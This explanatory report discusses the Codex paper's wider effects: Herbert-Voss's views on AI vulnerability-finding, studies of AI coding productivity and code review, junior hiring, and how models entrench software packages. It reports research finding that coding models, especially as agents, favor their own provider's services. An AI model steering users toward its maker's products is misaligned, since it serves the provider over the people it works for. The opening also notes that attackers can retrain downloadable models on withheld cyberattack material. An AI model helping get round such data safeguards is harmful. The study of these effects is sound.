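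The developer of a downloadable model can still act before releasing it, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. But someone who has the model can later train it on the missing material. Botacin taught GPT-3 to use libraries it previously couldn't handle, and showed that an attacker could automate this process with published documentation.

### Herbert-Voss after OpenAI

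Herbert-Voss told Goldman that by 2022 he had begun to see how quickly offensive capabilities could develop once powerful language models were widely available, including to malicious actors. He said this led him to leave OpenAI and start RunSybil as a research project. He co-founded the company in 2023 with Vlad Ionescu, who had led teams at Meta that tested its systems by attacking them. RunSybil sells an AI agent that tests customers' running software in a similar way. The company raised $40 million in March 2026.

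His reason for leaving suggests he thought the 2021 paper's reassuring conclusions would not hold for long. That is compatible with the paper, which limited those conclusions to models "at their current level of capability".

In the publicity for his keynote at the Black Hat Asia security conference in April 2026, Black Hat credits him with having "led the red team engagements" for the releases of GPT-3 and Codex. A red team deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find its weaknesses, so this makes it more likely that he ran some of the tests in Appendix G. But the credit comes from a speaker's biography and concerns the release of the models, and does not connect him to any particular experiment or passage in the paper.

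Herbert-Voss said in the keynote that doubling data, computing power and time was quadrupling models' capabilities, according to DigitalToday's summary of a report by The Register. If that is right, controls whose effectiveness grows sublinearly would quickly fall behind. But the summary does not explain how he measured capability, and a benchmark score capped at 100% cannot keep quadrupling.

He also argued that several open models working together could match Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, partly because different models catch different flaws. The evidence on this is mixed. AISLE, a security company, gave small open models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and found that they recovered much of the same analysis. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, points out that this test did not require models to search a large body of code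 unaided, which is much harder than explaining a flaw that someone has already identified. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that three leading commercial models and two open ones all failed to find two of the Mythos vulnerabilities without extremely revealing hints. Neither result settles what a well-designed combination of models could do, and both companies sell products in this market.

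Herbert-Voss thought experts were still needed to tune open models and to judge which reported bugs are real, and he did not conclude that attacks would soon run without people. He compared AI bug-finding to fuzzing, an older technique that feeds random data into a program to see whether it breaks, and said that both produce too many alerts. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) similarly reports that people who tested such models in real settings found that the models may still need considerable human expertise to work well.

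Accounts of the keynote differ on how good Mythos is. DigitalToday reports that Herbert-Voss called it strong on bugs ranging from easy to complex, while according to daily.dev's short summary of a Dark Reading report, it makes major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs. Both accounts are second-hand, so neither reliably shows what he thinks about the hardest cases.

He has a commercial interest in the subject. Companies that fear continuous automated attacks have more reason to buy continuous automated testing, and Black Hat's announcement says he would explain why testing at fixed intervals is obsolete. His point about human expertise is less useful for sales, because RunSybil advertises an agent that finds, exploits and documents vulnerabilities without human involvement. This makes the point somewhat more persuasive than his warnings, although complaining about too many false alerts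 also helps sell a product that promises to confirm each flaw by exploiting it.

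## Economic effects on software work and package choice

No known evidence links Herbert-Voss to the economic analysis in the Codex paper. The analysis is relevant here because it completes the paper's account of wider effects and because the time people spend reviewing code affects both the cost and the security of software. Chen and colleagues call the analysis "highly preliminary" and say they included it mainly to encourage further research.

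### Why faster coding saves less time than it seems

A code model can make software cheaper by helping programmers write code faster, but engineers also spend time conferring with colleagues, writing design specifications and upgrading existing systems. Using the model adds work, because someone has to describe the task precisely and review the result. Chen and colleagues therefore did not expect even a perfectly accurate model to reduce the labor cost of writing code to zero.

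A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Let c be the share of an engineer's time that goes into coding, s the factor by which coding speeds up, and r the extra time for prompting and review. The same work then takes this fraction of the original time:

T = (1 − c) + c/s + r

If coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes twice as fast, the engineer saves 20% of the total time. If prompting and review add back 5% of the original time, the saving drops to 15%. Even if the code appeared instantly and needed no review, the engineer would save only 40%.

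Chen and colleagues describe several possible outcomes without estimating how likely each one is. Better tools might displace some programmers or just make engineers more productive. They might also create new kinds of work, as when a few companies began to mention prompt writing in job listings after GPT-3 came out. The least welcome possibility is an "illusion of increased efficiency", in which programmers write more code but of lower quality, and the time they save goes into reviewing and testing it.

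The Codex paper advises that qualified people review the model's output before anyone runs or trusts it, unless other precautions are in place. A company can make its productivity figures look better by reviewing less, but this increases security risk, which may go unnoticed for a long time because insecure code often passes ordinary tests. Chen and colleagues also warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may become harder to prevent as models improve.

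### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on code review comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

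Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Part of that increase came from changes across the whole company, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

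Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of reviewers did not keep up:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
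| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The Codex paper suggested that the saved labor might move to review. At this company some of it did, since the average reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, but people also stopped reviewing much of the code.

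The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is little evidence about security, because a team may not notice a vulnerability until someone attacks it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. They also consider the company an unusually favorable case, because it put no limit on AI spending and had many new code repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant.

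### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed a much larger group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same period would have been less reliable, because some non-adopters were probably using AI privately.

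The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. Their combined effects shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing a product:

| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
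| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software directly. Excluding them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

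Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by treating each stage as a combination of material from the previous stage and further effort, such as review. If the material increases by a factor A and the effort stays the same, the stage's output increases by this factor:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to a small increase in material, and σ measures how easily material can replace effort. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. This limit, like the 40% ceiling in the earlier example, holds only while people still have to do the remaining work.

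In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not cover software that companies build for themselves.

Such in-house software may be where code models create new kinds of work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey does not show how much money this involved or whether the tools worked reliably, and purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment. But the survey result fits the Codex paper's expectation that code models would lower the barrier to building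 software. However, a department that builds its own tools may have nobody qualified to review them.

Across the two productivity studies, developers released more software and larger changes, so the efficiency gain is unlikely to be entirely illusory. But a manager who counted only lines of code or commits would greatly overestimate it.

### Programmers' jobs

There is little sign of mass displacement in overall employment. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, Lemire (2026) points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly. Overall figures like these can hide losses among particular groups, and they cannot show how many developers companies would have hired without AI.

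*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. Across all occupations exposed to AI, not just programming, employment among people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy.

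This is a correlation, and its timing makes the cause hard to establish. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) notes that conditions in exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and names rising interest rates and a correction after the pandemic as important factors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already argued in a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. However, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a 2025 study based on a US household survey that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.

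*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the study uses purchasing cycles that companies had set in advance, which are less likely to depend on their current hiring plans. It finds that adopting companies hired fewer early-career workers from outside but did not lose or dismiss more of their existing staff. This is good evidence that AI reduced junior hiring at those companies. It does not show that programming jobs fell overall, because the people they did not hire may have found technical work elsewhere.

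So far, displacement seems to affect people trying to enter the profession more than those already in it. This could eventually make the review problem worse, because a company that hires fewer juniors now may later have trouble finding engineers experienced enough to judge a model's code.

### How a model can entrench a software package

A programmer who needs a common function can often choose between several packages. Chen and colleagues were concerned that Codex would suggest some of them more often than others because of patterns in its training data. More people would then use the favored package and publish code that relies on it, and later models could learn from that code. A new package would be at a particular disadvantage, because a model cannot suggest something that did not exist when its training data was collected.

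Package choice matters even when packages are free, because a popular package benefits the people and companies behind it, and some free packages lead users to paid products. When programmers concentrate on fewer packages, a flaw in one can also affect more software. But widely used packages tend to work well together, and the model may suggest a better package than the programmer would have picked.

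The Codex team's test of package preference was small. They gave the model a comment about importing a machine learning package, followed by the word "import", and generated 100 completions. Six suggested TensorFlow and three suggested PyTorch, which does roughly the same job. If the model were equally likely to suggest either, nine suggestions would split at least this unevenly about half the time. The test therefore gives no good evidence that Codex preferred TensorFlow, let alone that it exaggerated a preference already present in its training data.

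Later research found much stronger preferences. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues asked eight models 100 times each to write the initial code for a deep learning project, using a prompt that did not name a package. Six models used TensorFlow in 75% to 100% of their answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, and a Mistral model always used Keras. A developer's choice of model could therefore largely determine the package they use.

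The models also tended to favor older packages. For web servers, they used Flask (released in 2010) in 88% of responses and FastAPI (2018) in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining popularity faster. For data analysis, they often used pandas and never its newer competitor Polars. Twist and colleagues measured popularity by GitHub stars, which reflect interest rather than quality, so these results do not prove that the newer packages were better choices. The models tested are also old by late 2026 standards.

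Chen and colleagues thought the effect might be small at first because programmers would mostly import packages they already knew. Coding agents make this less true by choosing more of the packages themselves, but an existing project limits their choices. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by agents and found that only 1.3% added a new package to a project. The agents used 3,988 different external packages, far more than the 32 to 39 that each model used in Twist and colleagues' benchmark tasks. Much of this variety may come from the projects rather than the agents, since the pull requests covered 1,832 repositories with different needs. A model's preferences probably matter most at the start of a project, before anyone has chosen its main packages.

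A company that sells both a model and other software services may also benefit if the model favors those services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 kinds of programming task that could be completed with services from several companies. The researchers compared how often a model chose services from its own provider or a close partner with how often unaffiliated models chose the same services. When writing code directly, six of ten affiliated models showed a significant bias, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents, the bias reached 39.2 points.

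Catal and colleagues also found that after an agent chose an affiliated service in the first file of a project, it often used the same provider for unrelated tasks in later files, up to 90.3% of the time for one model. Some of this may reflect a general preference for the provider rather than the influence of the first choice. The study does not show that any company trained its model to do this, but customers could become dependent on one provider even if none did.

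It is less clear whether code models have already changed which packages succeed. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that package authors lose some of their reward when people use their packages through AI, because many authors depend on direct attention from users. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested whether the role of lasting personal advantage, relative to luck, in authors' success changed after ChatGPT's release. They detected no change after accounting for longer careers. Their study follows authors rather than competing packages, so code models could have shifted users between packages without affecting the result.
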